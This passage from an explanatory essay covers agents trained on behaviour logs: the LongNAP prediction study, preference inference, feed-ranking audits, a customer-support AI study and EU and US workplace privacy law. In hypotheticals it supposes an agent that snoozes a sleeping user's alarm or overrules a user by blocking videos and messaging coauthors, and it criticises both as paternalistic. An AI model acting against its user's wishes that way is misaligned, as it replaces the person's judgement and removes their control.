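LongNAP's advantage over other models varied from person to person. For a participant who used the phone almost only to fill in surveys, LongNAP scored 0.46, while Gemini scored 0.42 without any training. For someone who looked at houses by day and switched between social media apps at night, LongNAP scored 0.39 and the best alternative scored 0.24. When Shaikh and colleagues trained one model on data from ten people and tested it on five others, it averaged 0.26, compared with 0.23 for Gemini. Most of LongNAP's advantage therefore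 depends on having records of the person whose actions it predicts.

### Acting on the prediction

Shaikh and colleagues also released SleepWalk, a demonstration that passes LongNAP's predictions to an off-the-shelf computer-use agent, which carries out the predicted actions. They present it as a simple version of an assistant that finishes predictable tasks, and report no tests of it.

One of the paper's examples shows why this is difficult. A user snoozes an alarm at 7:00, 7:01 and 7:02, and the model predicts that the user will snooze it again. The prediction is sensible, but an agent that acted on it would silence the alarm while the user slept, and a user who had meant to get up would be late for work. Shaikh and colleagues also note that a habitual procrastinator may not want a model that helps them procrastinate. If LongNAP predicted such a person more accurately, an agent acting on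 its predictions would reproduce their procrastination more closely.

Acting only on confident predictions would prevent some errors but might make this problem worse. LongNAP's predictions will tend to agree with each other when the user's behavior is repetitive, and many bad habits are repetitive.

The agent's actions could also contaminate the log. Shaikh and colleagues describe PowerNAP, a version of LongNAP that trains continuously on the user's activity. If the agent snoozed the alarm, PowerNAP might learn that the user had snoozed it again, unless the software separated the agent's actions from the user's. Offering each action and learning from what the user accepts, as Cursor does with code, wouldn't solve the problem either, because a procrastinator may well accept a funny video.

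### Inferring what people want from what they do

Economists often infer what people want from what they choose, an approach called revealed preference. If someone regularly buys tea when coffee costs the same, they presumably prefer tea. The economist Amartya Sen argued in the 1970s that actions are not a reliable guide to preferences, and *Recommended Selves* (2026) applies his criticism to systems that recommend content based on users' behaviour.

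*Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used* (2024) contrasts revealed preferences with considered preferences, the choices people would make if they had adequate information, more options and enough self-control. A user who dismisses a security update may lack any of these. She may be wrong about how long the update takes, or she may be putting off a chore she intends to do.

Inverse reinforcement learning is an algorithmic version of this kind of inference. It involves searching for a reward that would explain observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning involves searching for behaviour that earns a given reward. An agent given the right reward could pursue the person's goal in new situations, or by better means than the person used.

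Early methods looked for a reward under which the observed behaviour did better than the alternatives. A later and more popular approach assumes that people choose better actions more often:

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{R(a)}}{\sum_b e^{R(b)}}$$

$P(a)$ is the probability that the person chooses action $a$, $R(a)$ is their reward for that action, and the sum covers all the available actions $b$. If a user snoozes the alarm on nine mornings out of ten, the formula implies that the reward for snoozing is about 2.2 higher than the reward for getting up, because $e^{2.2}$ is about 9. The formula allows for random mistakes, but not for consistent ones, such as snoozing nearly every morning against one's own wishes. Recording more mornings like these would make the estimate more precise without correcting that error.

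Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that no amount of observation can remove this ambiguity. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which contains all the person's biases and mistakes and turns the reward into a policy, $\pi = p(R)$. Someone who knew $\pi$ perfectly would still have to work out which planner and reward produced it.

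For any policy and any reward, some planner connects the two. The proof is very short: take a planner that produces $\pi$ whatever the reward is. For the user who keeps snoozing, this allows explanations such as these:

| What the user wants | How the user chooses |
|---|---|
| To sleep longer | Always takes the best action |
| To get up | Always takes the worst action |
| Nothing in particular | Snoozes regardless |
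| To get up | Sensibly, but with too much weight on the next few minutes |

All four explanations predict the same behaviour, so they fit the log equally well, but they call for different agents. An agent should snooze the alarm if it is meant to help the user sleep longer, but not if it is meant to help the user get up.

An obvious response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation, and argue that this doesn't help. Most people would find the last row of the table the most plausible, but it requires a description of the bias, so the cruder explanations are simpler. Reversing both the goals and the planner also gives an explanation of nearly the same length, in which the person wants the opposite of everything and is consistently bad at getting it. (This part of the argument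 depends on using a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language in which any chosen explanation is the shortest.)

To get further, a designer needs assumptions about what people want or how they go wrong, which observation alone can't supply. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. People constantly make them about each other, and often agree. The user who snoozes the alarm at seven also set it the night before. A friend would probably take setting the alarm as the real wish and snoozing it as a lapse, but the log records both actions without showing which one reflects what the user wants.

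This matters when a designer wants SleepWalk to act in the user's interest. It doesn't limit how well LongNAP can predict, because prediction doesn't require knowing the user's goals.

### When longer visits mean less benefit

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, explore in detail one normative assumption, that people have an impulsive side and a reflective side and that the reflective side's preferences are the real ones. In their example, a party guest absent-mindedly eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. A host who refills the bowl may make things worse, because the guest may have been hoping someone would take it away.

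Their model describes someone looking through a feed of posts or videos. After each item, there is a probability $q$ that the user's reflective side still wants more. Until it has had enough, each item gives an average benefit of $v$. There is also a probability $p$ that an item is so tempting that the user goes on to the next one without deciding to. Each item takes time that the user could have spent on something else worth $W$. On average, a visit then has

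$$\text{length} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \text{net benefit} = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

In each formula, the first term covers the part of the visit that the user wanted. The second covers the items after that, which cost time and give the user nothing. If the net benefit would be negative, the user stays away altogether. With $v = 2$ and $W = 1$, different feeds give these results:

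| Feed | $q$ | $p$ | Items per visit | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not tempting | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Tempting | 0.90 | 0.80 | 14 | 6 |
| Very tempting | 0.90 | 0.90 | 19 | 1 |
| Extremely tempting | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| Not tempting, but interesting for longer | 0.95 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

A visit of 19 items looks much like a visit of 20 in a log, but the very tempting feed gives the user a benefit of 1 and the interesting one a benefit of 20. If a company keeps making its feed more tempting because visits are getting longer, the user will eventually quit, as heavy users of social media sometimes do. This can happen even when the company wants to benefit its users, as Kleinberg and colleagues assume it does, because it wrongly treats the length of their visits as a measure of how much they benefit.

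### An audit of Twitter

That model assumes a conflict between what people do and what they want. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) looked for this conflict on Twitter, now X, in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. The site ranked tweets by predicting whether the user would engage with them, such as by replying, reposting or lingering for at least two minutes.

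In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts each person followed. They showed participants both sets in random order and asked, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see more like it. Comparing the two sets helps separate the effect of the ranking from the effect of the user's choice of whom to follow.

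The researchers measured differences in standard deviations (SD), which describe how much answers vary. A difference of 0.2 SD is usually considered small. Tweets chosen by the ranking expressed more anger (0.47 SD) and more hostility towards their authors' political opponents (0.24 SD). Participants wanted the political tweets it chose less than the latest ones from accounts they followed (−0.18 SD). But Twitter's own experiments had shown that the ranking made people spend more time on the site.

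This is evidence of a gap between engagement and stated wishes, but mainly for political tweets. Across all tweets, participants slightly preferred the ranking's choices (0.06 SD). The participants were also volunteers, who were younger and more often Democrats than typical Twitter users, and the study measured their reactions at only one point in time. Their stated wishes are imperfect evidence too, since some may have given the answer that sounded more respectable.

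*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in data collected from 715 American users of X in autumn 2024. The researchers used a language model to identify the values that posts expressed, such as tradition or caring for others, and compared these with the values the users said they held. On a scale from −1 to 1, the correlation was 0.302 for posts from accounts that users followed, but −0.150 for the values that the ranking promoted among those posts.

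Replies may be part of the reason. Users tended to like and repost posts that matched their values, but this was much less true of the posts they replied to, perhaps because people often reply to disagree. X's published code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times as much weight as a predicted like. But the data on participants' own engagement included only about 65 replies, too few to confirm this explanation.

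LongNAP's reward makes no such distinctions. The model gets the same reward for correctly predicting that a user will send an angry reply as for correctly predicting that they will thank a friend.

### Remedies and the charge of paternalism

The most direct remedy is to ask people what they want. Milli and colleagues used each participant's answers to rerank the roughly 20 tweets they had collected for that person. The ten highest-ranked tweets were less angry and less partisan than those Twitter chose, almost entirely because they included fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the participant's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Ranking tweets by what people say they want may therefore mean they hear less from those who disagree with them.

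Surveys also produce far less data than clicks do. A company that earns money from advertising may not want to act on the answers if doing so means that users spend less time on its site. But some companies have found that using survey answers makes people more likely to keep coming back, according to a workshop that Milli and colleagues cite.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using a few survey answers to find out which kinds of content make longer visits worse for the user. A company could then rely on engagement for the other kinds. It could also count how often people return, since long visits by a shrinking number of users suggest that the content is tempting rather than useful. Another option is to insert breaks, which give users a chance to reflect and stop. A break interrupts people who want to continue but does them little harm.

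A phone agent could similarly show the user the habits it has found and ask which ones to take over. The user might tell it to pay the phone bill every month but never to touch the alarm. This would use LongNAP to find routines, which it does well, and leave the decision to the user. But users would have to answer more questions, and they can't foresee every situation in which a useful routine becomes a mistake.

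An agent that goes further and overrules what the user does could be called paternalistic. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the wishes of a person's reflective side as their "actual" preferences, but someone who watches videos instead of revising a paper may need the rest, or may be waiting for the result of an experiment. An agent that stopped the videos and messaged the coauthors would be replacing the user's judgement with its designer's view of how the user should spend their time.

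The charge is weaker when the agent follows the user's own instruction, such as to block videos until five o'clock. But if the user asks to remove the block at three, the designer still has to decide whether the agent should follow the earlier instruction or the later one. Letting the user remove the block after a short delay seems a reasonable compromise, because it gives them time to think and leaves the decision with them. Kleinberg and colleagues also warn against treating everything tempting as harmful, since tempting content can be valuable. A company could eliminate all regretted use by driving its users away, but that would not make them better off.

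### Who sees the screen

A log of everything on someone's phone is at least as sensitive as the recordings at Meta. Stanford's ethics board approved collecting and annotating the screenshots, and the researchers did all their modelling on secure servers approved for personal data. They trained LongNAP, an open model, on machines they managed themselves. To caption the screenshots, they sent them to Google's Gemini through private channels that the university had vetted. They used Gemini because the university had approved only Google's cloud services for health data.

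Shaikh and colleagues acknowledge that such precautions would be very hard for individuals to take. They also expect users to disclose more than they otherwise would, because recording is easy and people want a helpful assistant. They mention the "privacy paradox", the finding that people reveal more than they say they intend to. This is another gap between stated and revealed preferences, and a company that looked only at behaviour might conclude that its users don't care about privacy.

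The main safeguard the LongNAP paper proposes is to run and train the model on the user's own device, which it expects to become practical as models get cheaper. Until then, a small local model could remove private details before the device sends the rest to a larger model elsewhere. Keeping everything on the device would prevent a breach like Meta's, but it would not help if somebody got hold of the phone or if the user's employer managed it. PowerNAP discards its training data after use but never clears its memory, so a note that the user procrastinates could remain there for years.

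*Anticipate and Learn* (2026), a paper on assistants that prepare for a user's future needs, avoids the problem in research by using invented scenarios instead of personal data. For real products, it recommends collecting less data, limiting how long the system keeps it, recording who accesses it, allowing deletion and asking for explicit consent. Invented scenarios are good for testing whether an assistant works, but they can't teach it a particular person's habits, and learning those habits gave LongNAP most of its advantage.

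The user's consent doesn't cover the other people who appear on the user's screen. When a friend texts a participant about an illness, the message can appear in a screenshot, then in a caption, and then in one of LongNAP's notes. Shaikh and colleagues do not discuss these people, although one of the search queries they print, "message Michael Diyi reminder", names two people other than the user. Processing on the device would keep the friend's message off a company's servers, but an agent could still act on it. The friend may have legal rights over the recording but can't use them without knowing it exists.

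## Customer-support chats and learning from the best workers

LongNAP learns whatever habits the phone's owner has. An employer with thousands of people doing the same job can instead find out who does it best and train mainly on their records. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studies a customer-support AI tool that learned this way. The tool suggests replies, which human support workers can send, edit or ignore.

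Most of the workers are in the Philippines, and they answer questions for a large American company that sells business software to small firms. Customers write to them about things like payroll, taxes and account access. A chat lasts about 40 minutes on average, and the worker spends most of it finding out what is wrong.

### Giving more weight to the best workers

The tool's developer, a separate company, started with OpenAI's language model GPT-3 and trained it further on past chats, each labelled with outcomes such as whether the worker solved the problem and how long it took. The developer also gave more weight to chats by top performers. This resembles the weighted form of behaviour cloning described earlier, except that the weight depends partly on who acted.

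A made-up example shows the effect. Suppose 100 customers write that they can't log in. Top performers handle 20 of these chats, and in 15 of them they ask about the problem before suggesting a solution. Other workers handle 80 chats and ask first in only 20. A model that copies all the chats equally will ask first 35% of the time. If each top performer's chat counts $w$ times as much as anyone else's, the probability becomes

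$$p = \frac{15w + 20}{20w + 80}$$

This rate is 50% when $w$ is 4 and 61% when $w$ is 10. It never exceeds 75%, the rate among the top performers, unless the model always takes its most likely action. The top performers in the study did tend to ask more questions at the start, which took time but kept them from solving the wrong problem.

The outcome of a single chat is weak evidence of skill, because almost anyone can help a customer who has forgotten a password. A worker's average over hundreds of chats is much better evidence, provided the best workers don't get the easiest customers. This company assigned each chat to whoever was available, so the comparison was fair. Meta would find it harder to rank the "really smart people" it wanted to record, because engineers work on different problems and the best engineers may get the hardest problems.

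Selecting people also selects their other habits, as with the drivers who always stop completely. If the best workers happen to open with a joke about the weather, the model will learn the joke too. Who counts as a top performer also depends on what the employer measures. This company measured speed, the share of problems solved and customer survey results. If it had measured only speed, the model might have learned from people who got rid of customers quickly.

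The developer then trained the model further to prefer replies that showed empathy and pointed to the right documentation, so its suggestions reflect the developer's wishes as well as the workers' habits. The tool suggests nothing on topics with too little training data.

### What changed when workers got the tool

The company introduced the tool gradually, mostly between autumn 2020 and early 2021. Only two people ran the training sessions, and the budget limited the number of users. Managers sent members of the same team to different sessions so that enough people remained to answer customers. Two colleagues doing the same job in the same office could therefore get the tool at different times, which let the researchers compare them.

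They had data on 5,172 workers, of whom 1,636 got the tool. Workers with the tool resolved 2.5 problems an hour, and those who never got it resolved 1.7. However, the workers who got it had already been resolving 2.0 an hour beforehand. To separate the tool's effect from such differences, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated

$$y_{it} = \delta_t + \alpha_i + \beta\,\mathrm{AI}_{it} + \gamma X_{it} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

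Here $y_{it}$ is the number of problems that worker $i$ resolved per hour in month $t$, and $\mathrm{AI}_{it}$ is 1 if the worker had the tool that month and 0 otherwise. The term $\alpha_i$ accounts for lasting differences between workers, $\delta_t$ for anything that affected everyone in a given month, such as tax season, and $X_{it}$ for experience. The effect of the tool is $\beta$, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is chance variation. The estimate of $\beta$ was 0.30 problems an hour, an increase of 15%. Without the adjustments for individual workers and their experience, the estimated increase would have been 24%.

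This method assumes that workers who got the tool early would otherwise have followed the same trend as their colleagues. That would be false if managers chose people who were about to improve anyway. A pilot that gave the tool to about 25 randomly chosen workers had similar results. This is reassuring, but the researchers didn't know who was in the pilot's control group, so they had to compare these workers with everyone else who lacked the tool.

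Most of the gain was in speed. Chats became 3.7 minutes shorter, and workers handled more of them at once. The share of problems they solved rose by 1.3 percentage points from 82%, an increase that could be due to chance, and customer satisfaction hardly changed.

The effect differed greatly between workers. The least skilled fifth resolved 36% more problems an hour, while the most skilled fifth showed no significant change. New workers who had the tool from the start reached 2.5 problems an hour after two months, a level that took others eight to ten months.

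The best workers solved a slightly smaller share of problems with the tool, and their customers were slightly less satisfied. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the tool's recommendations distracted these workers or led them to send an adequate reply instead of writing a better one. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, also found signs that AI can disrupt top performers' workflows.

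Unsurprisingly, top performers have little to learn from a model trained to imitate them, but it can still help with problems that any one worker seldom sees. The tool shortened chats by about 14% on moderately rare topics, compared with 10% on the most common ones and 11% on the rarest. Thousands of workers together will have answered many questions about deducting child support from wages, for example, even though each may get one only occasionally.

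### What workers could do without it

A worker who becomes faster with the tool may have learned something or may just be relying on its suggestions. Technical failures that sometimes stopped the tool for minutes or hours helped to distinguish the two. On 10 September 2020, for example, an engineer crashed it during a test.

During these outages, workers who had used the tool still finished chats faster than they had before they got it. They had hardly sped up if the outage came one month after they got the tool, but were clearly faster if it came after three months. Workers who had followed the suggestions closely from the beginning improved, while those who mostly ignored them did not. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think workers learn by trying a suggestion and seeing how the customer reacts.

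This is fairly good evidence of lasting habits, but outages were rare, so the estimates are imprecise. The outage data also record only how long each chat lasted, not whether the worker solved the problem. And people who follow suggestions closely may be faster learners anyway.

Messages by low-skilled and high-skilled workers also became more similar with the tool. Their similarity rose from 0.55 to 0.61, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. This is a substantial change, since a high-skilled worker's own messages from before and after the tool's introduction scored only 0.67. Some of the increase could reflect changes in what customers were asking about.

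### Skill that nobody wrote down

Much of what a good support worker knows is tacit knowledge, or know-how that people can use but can't state as rules. For example, a worker may sense when a customer needs reassurance before instructions but be unable to explain how. Brynjolfsson and Li (2024), in *The Economics of Generative AI*, describe the expert systems of the 1980s, which used hundreds or thousands of "if…then" rules based on interviews with experts and had limited commercial success. In interviews, experts can only report what they can put into words, but a log of their chats also contains the results of skills they can't explain.

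Managers at the software company also had trouble passing on this skill. They coached each worker weekly, but they could review only a few chats and often just told people to be quicker. Telling them to ask more questions at the beginning would have been more useful.

Once a model has learned a worker's skill, the employer can offer that skill to thousands of people at little extra cost. The employer also keeps the skill when the worker leaves, which matters in customer support, where by some estimates 60% of workers leave each year.

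A top performer therefore produces valuable training examples as well as solving problems. The company paid workers an hourly wage, plus bonuses for meeting targets such as chats per hour. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention no payment for the examples, and the people who supplied many of the best ones gained the least from the tool. They could even lose money if everyone else starts meeting the targets and the company raises them in response.

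The employer may have its own reason to pay workers for helping to train the tool. Top performers followed more of the tool's suggestions over time, so their chats may contain fewer original solutions for the next version to learn from. The tool didn't get noticeably worse during the study, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues think paying people to contribute to training could become important.

### Data as labour

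In *Should We Treat Data as Labor?*, Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues (2018) proposed treating data at least partly as the product of users' labour. They were writing mainly about people who use online services. Companies had come to regard these people's data as free. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues argue that this ignores users' contribution, gives them little incentive to provide better data and distributes the gains unequally. They also argue that, because a few dominant companies acquire most of the data, users need competition, regulation or a "data labor movement" to get a fair price. Lanier and Weyl, two of the proposal's originators, also hope it could provide income and a sense of purpose if many traditional occupations disappear.

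The proposal is harder to apply to employees, because their employer already pays them for the work. Somebody who writes a training manual on company time doesn't get royalties when colleagues read it. This objection is strong when workers know before taking the job that a model will be trained on their answers, and can ask for a higher wage, but it is weaker when they agreed to a wage for answering customers before anybody planned the training. Because turnover is so high, many of these workers may have left before the tool existed, so a bonus for current staff wouldn't reach them.

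Another objection is that one person's record adds very little, which is usually true but can be misleading. Suppose a tool learns from three workers, A, B and C. A and B both know a trick that makes the tool worth $60,000, and C knows a different one worth $40,000.

| Worker | Loss if only this worker's chats are missing | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| A | $0 | $30,000 |
| B | $0 | $30,000 |
| C | $40,000 | $40,000 |
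| Total | $40,000 | $100,000 |

The company could do without either one of A and B, so each seems to contribute nothing, yet it would lose $60,000 if it had neither. The Shapley value, a formula from game theory, avoids this problem by adding the workers in every possible order and averaging how much each one increases the total. A adds $60,000 when A comes before B and nothing otherwise, so A's average is $30,000. The example also shows why workers might bargain collectively, since A and B could demand something only if they acted together.

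Dividing the money is still difficult in practice. An exact calculation for 200 workers would require knowing how much the tool would be worth if it were trained on data from each possible group of them, and there are about $10^{60}$ such groups. Companies could estimate the shares from a sample of groups, but they would still have to train many models. The formula also divides the tool's whole value among the workers, leaving nothing for the developer who built it, so people would still have to negotiate the workers' total share.

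Paying workers for their time is much simpler. One manager told Brynjolfsson and colleagues that some contact centres already have their most skilled workers review the AI's suggestions and write better ones. An employer can pay for that work by the hour.

### What companies pay for expertise

Many AI companies buy expertise in this simpler way. Mercor, a company that recruits experts to train AI, hired 30,000 contractors in 2025, according to Fortune (2026). They earned an average of $86 an hour for grading an AI system's work on tasks such as drafting a legal brief. Mercor now advertises an average of $90 an hour and says it pays out more than $4 million a day.

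The pay is for judging AI work, not for being recorded at a job. The same is true in a case reported by The Information, in which data companies are paying heating and air-conditioning firms $150,000 for data. The owner it interviewed, Robby Hogle, thinks up tedious tasks from his business, such as processing invoices, and ranks how well different models do them. *Inside OpenAI's New Experiment* (Abdullahi, 2026) explains that OpenAI's contractors upload real work from past or current jobs to help test its models.

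People who sell recordings of themselves usually earn less. PYMNTS's *Your Daily Life Is Now a Data Product* describes a man who earns $15 an hour for video of his movements, a welding apprentice who sold recordings of his phone calls for $0.50 a minute, and a man who got $80 for filming two hours of housework. None of these recordings required professional expertise, so their prices don't show what a recording of a skilled lawyer at work would cost.

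SimpleClosure, a company that helps startups close down, lets them license records of skilled office work, such as internal messages, emails, documents and source code. The proceeds go to the startup, not to the employees who did the work. Gizmodo explains that AI developers use these records to build simulated workplaces in which agents practise tasks. The captioning company cielo24 sold 13 years of records, including "every Slack joke", according to a Forbes report quoted in beSpacific's *AI's New Training Data*.

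According to heise online's *Lucrative internal data*, SimpleClosure has handled almost 100 such data sets for a total of more than $1 million. The article gives a typical price of $10,000 to $100,000, but those totals imply an average near the bottom of that range. At Mercor's rates, $10,000 buys about three weeks of one expert's time. The data sets' prices may be modest partly because a company that is closing can't hold out for more. But an expert who grades an AI's work also gives the developer judgments of quality that old messages lack.

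SimpleClosure says it removes all personal data before a sale. Even thorough removal wouldn't give former employees a say in the sale.

### Whether the recorded workers lost their jobs

Some Meta employees feared that they were training their replacements. Evidence that this had happened somewhere would have to show that a company trained an AI system on records of its workers' activity and then employed fewer of them because the system was doing their work.

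*Generative AI at Work* documents only the training. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on wages or on how many people the company wanted to employ. They calculate that the company could have handled the same number of problems with 12% fewer working hours, but they don't know whether it cut any hours. Better support might also lead more customers to ask for help. Newer workers were less likely to leave once they had the tool, though managers may have given the tool to people they expected to stay.

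If the company did need fewer people, it might not have to dismiss anyone. With 60% of workers leaving each year, an employer that stopped hiring would shrink its staff by 12% within about three months. Counting layoffs would therefore miss much of the effect.

In other documented cases, the job loss came before the training. The employees of cielo24 lost their jobs because the company closed, and their messages were sold afterwards. beSpacific's *Laid-off lawyers, history PhDs, scientists now part of a miserable gig economy* quotes an article by The Verge and New York Magazine about Katya, who worked in content marketing until AI automated much of the work. She then answered an advertisement for copywriting jobs that turned out to involve training AI. The article doesn't trace her displacement to recordings of her own work. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*,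 a union report on American data workers, lists training AI to automate jobs as one of the technology's risks. This shows that the union is concerned, but it isn't evidence that any particular worker was replaced.

The support workers' experience in 2020 and 2021 is a poor guide to what employers will do next. GPT-3 needed a person to check its replies, but current models can complete long tasks on their own. An employer with the same chats could now try to train an agent that answers customers directly. If the agent worked, the employer would have little reason to hire novices, who benefited most from the original tool.

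## What privacy and employment law require of such recording

The legal limits on recording employees to train an agent depend mostly on where they work. In the European Union, an employer has to justify the recording, limit it and often negotiate over it first. In the United States, an employer usually has to do little more than tell employees about the recording, and many states don't require even that.

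Suppose the office worker who booked a meeting room has 500 colleagues in Munich, New York and San Francisco. Their company wants to record everyone's screens and keystrokes for six months to train an agent.

### Finding a legal basis in Europe

The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), covers any information about an identifiable person. That includes nearly everything in a behaviour log, even if the company replaces each employee's name with a number. To use such data, the company needs at least one of the six legal bases listed in Article 6.

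Consent from the employees in Munich only counts if they give it freely and can withdraw it later. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators, thinks consent is the wrong basis for most uses of data at work, because people who depend on an employer for their wages can't easily refuse. Consent can still be valid if refusing has no bad consequences at all, so the company could ask for volunteers. But a large bonus for taking part might undermine their consent, because refusing would mean giving up the bonus.

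A second legal basis covers whatever is necessary to carry out a contract, such as using an employee's bank details to pay her. The company can employ somebody to book meeting rooms without training an agent, so it can't rely on this basis either.

That leaves "legitimate interests", which requires a three-part test but not consent. Opinion 28/2024 (EDPB, 2024) explains how the test applies to AI models.

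The company first has to name an interest that is lawful, specific and real. Building an agent to take over routine office work would probably qualify. Recording people to find out whether the recordings are useful, as Meta may have done, is a weaker reason.

The recording must also be necessary, meaning that nothing less intrusive would achieve the same purpose. This is hard to show if the agent only has to learn to use menus, because paid annotators can demonstrate that, as OpenCUA's did. The company has a stronger case if it wants the agent to learn internal procedures that no outsider could demonstrate. Even then, a few employees recording selected tasks might be enough.

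Finally, the company has to weigh its interest against those of the people in the recordings. The outcome depends largely on what those people could reasonably expect. An employee probably expects her company to scan attachments for viruses, but not to train a model on her chats with colleagues. A sentence in a privacy policy isn't enough to establish that she expects it. Safeguards can strengthen the company's case. The EDPB's suggestions include an unconditional opt-out and a delay between collecting data and training on it, so that people have time to object.

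A programme that recorded a few work applications and let anyone decline might well pass this test. I expect continuous recording of 500 people's entire working day to fail it, mainly because the company could get most of what it needs in less intrusive ways.

### Reusing records that already exist

Many employers already have detailed logs, collected to detect intruders or check the quality of customer service. Training an agent on these would be cheap, but under the GDPR's rule of purpose limitation, a company may not freely reuse data it collected for something else. Unless people consent to the new purpose or a law provides for it, the new purpose must be compatible with the original one. To judge compatibility, the company must consider how closely the two purposes are related, the circumstances in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data is, how the reuse could affect people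 and what safeguards there are.

Training an agent on a security log would probably be incompatible with the log's original purpose, because catching intruders has little to do with that, and the agent might eventually do the recorded employees' work. Using customer-support chats to suggest better replies to the same company's customers is close to the chats' original purpose, but selling them to an AI developer is not.

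The rule also means that a company that records employees to train an agent can't simply use the recordings later to decide who deserves a promotion. Meta promised its American employees that it wouldn't do this, but in Munich it would be legally required not to, even without a promise.

### Too much on the screen

A related rule, data minimisation, limits what the company may collect even for a permitted purpose. On 19 December 2024, the French regulator, the CNIL, applied this rule to screen capture and fined a property company €40,000. Botchorichvili's *France* discusses the decision as a warning about monitoring people who work from home.

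The company used tracking software on some employees' computers from September 2021 to October 2022, according to the law firm Arthur Cox (2025). The software took regular screenshots and recorded a period of inactivity when someone didn't touch the keyboard or mouse for 3 to 15 minutes, according to Enforcement Tracker, a database of GDPR fines. The company also filmed its office staff continuously. The regulator found that the company had collected too much data, lacked a legal basis, informed employees poorly, neglected security and carried out no impact assessment.

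The fine was small because the CNIL took the company's size and turnover into account, according to Lewis Silkin (2025), another law firm. GDPR fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and the CNIL had earlier fined Amazon €32 million over its monitoring of employees.

The decision doesn't directly settle whether an employer may take screenshots to train an agent, because the property company was measuring productivity. An agent's developer doesn't need to score anyone or dock their pay. But screenshots capture the same private messages whatever their purpose, and Lewis Silkin reports that the British regulator also thinks monitoring by screen capture tends to collect too much data.

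Germany's Federal Labour Court reached a similar result for keystrokes in 2017. An employer had installed software that logged everything a web developer typed and took screenshots, then dismissed him for doing private work. The court refused to let the employer use the logs because the recording had started without any concrete suspicion against the developer.

To satisfy the rule, the company in Munich would have to decide what its agent needs to learn and record only that. An agent learning which bug reports are urgent has to read the reports, but it doesn't need to see the calendar or the chat window. The rule is meant to prevent companies from recording everything because some of it might turn out to be useful.

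Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits using data about health, religion, political opinions, trade union membership and several other matters unless a specific exception applies, and legitimate interests are not an exception. In a 2023 case about Meta's collection of data on its users, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the prohibition covers a whole set of data if a company collects it in bulk without separating out the sensitive parts. One message about a colleague's surgery could therefore bring an entire day's recording under the prohibition. The safest remedy is to filter out such messages on the employee's laptop before the company stores anything, though no filter will catch them all.

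Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB's advice on AI models, does not cover sensitive data or when a new purpose for using data is compatible with the original one. A company could follow the Opinion closely and still break the law on either point.

### Impact assessments and works councils

If the recording is likely to pose high risks, the company must assess them in writing before it starts recording. Under European regulators' guidance, two of nine warning signs are usually enough to require an assessment. Recording 500 employees involves at least three, because it is systematic monitoring, it affects people in a weak position to object, and it uses new technology. The company must explain in the assessment why the recording is necessary, what could go wrong and what it will do about it. If serious risks remain, the company must consult the regulator before it records anybody.

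The employees in Munich may also have a works council, a body they elect to represent them. German law gives a works council a say in any technical system for monitoring behaviour or performance. The courts apply this to every system capable of such monitoring, even if the company only wants to train an agent. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board decides, and the company can't start recording until it does. French employers have to consult their works council but can go ahead if it disapproves.

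A works council can demand things that privacy law doesn't provide, such as a promise that nobody will lose their job to the agent, but it can't sign away employees' rights under the GDPR. The Court of Justice ruled in December 2024 that an agreement between an employer and a works council has to meet the regulation's ordinary requirements, and that courts may check whether it does.

### The proposed changes on AI training

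In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to make AI training easier, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The GDPR amendments have not passed, but another part of the package, which postponed deadlines in the EU's AI Act, has been in force since July 2026.

The Commission wanted to add an article, 88c, letting companies rely on legitimate interests to train and operate AI. It also wanted to narrow the definition of personal data. *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, from the European Parliament, explains that data with the names replaced would no longer have counted as personal for a company that had no way to work out whose it was.

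National governments still opposed the new article in April 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. The Council, which represents them, announced its negotiating position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Council had by then restored the article as Article 88bis but rejected the narrower definition of personal data, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Its position would also allow some use of sensitive data in training, with safeguards.

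The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027 (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026; KIberblick, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026). The institutions can negotiate a final text only after that, and any of its provisions can change until they agree.

People disagree about how much Article 88bis would change. *AI*, a statement by the privacy campaign group noyb, argues that the article would automatically make almost any use of personal data for AI lawful, and that the safeguards it mentions already apply to all processing. KIberblick points out that companies often rely on legitimate interests for training already, so the article would mainly settle a legal dispute in their favour. KIberblick's reading seems closer to the text, because the article refers to the existing legal basis, which includes weighing the company's interests against other people's. But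 noyb is right about the safeguards, and regulators might well become less strict once the law names AI training as a legitimate interest.

The change would help the company in Munich with only one of its problems. The company would still have to limit what it records, assess the risks and reach an agreement with the works council.

### What American employers may do

The employees in New York and San Francisco have much less protection. No federal law gives private-sector employees a general right to privacy at work. The closest is the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986, which prohibits intercepting messages but has exceptions that favor employers.

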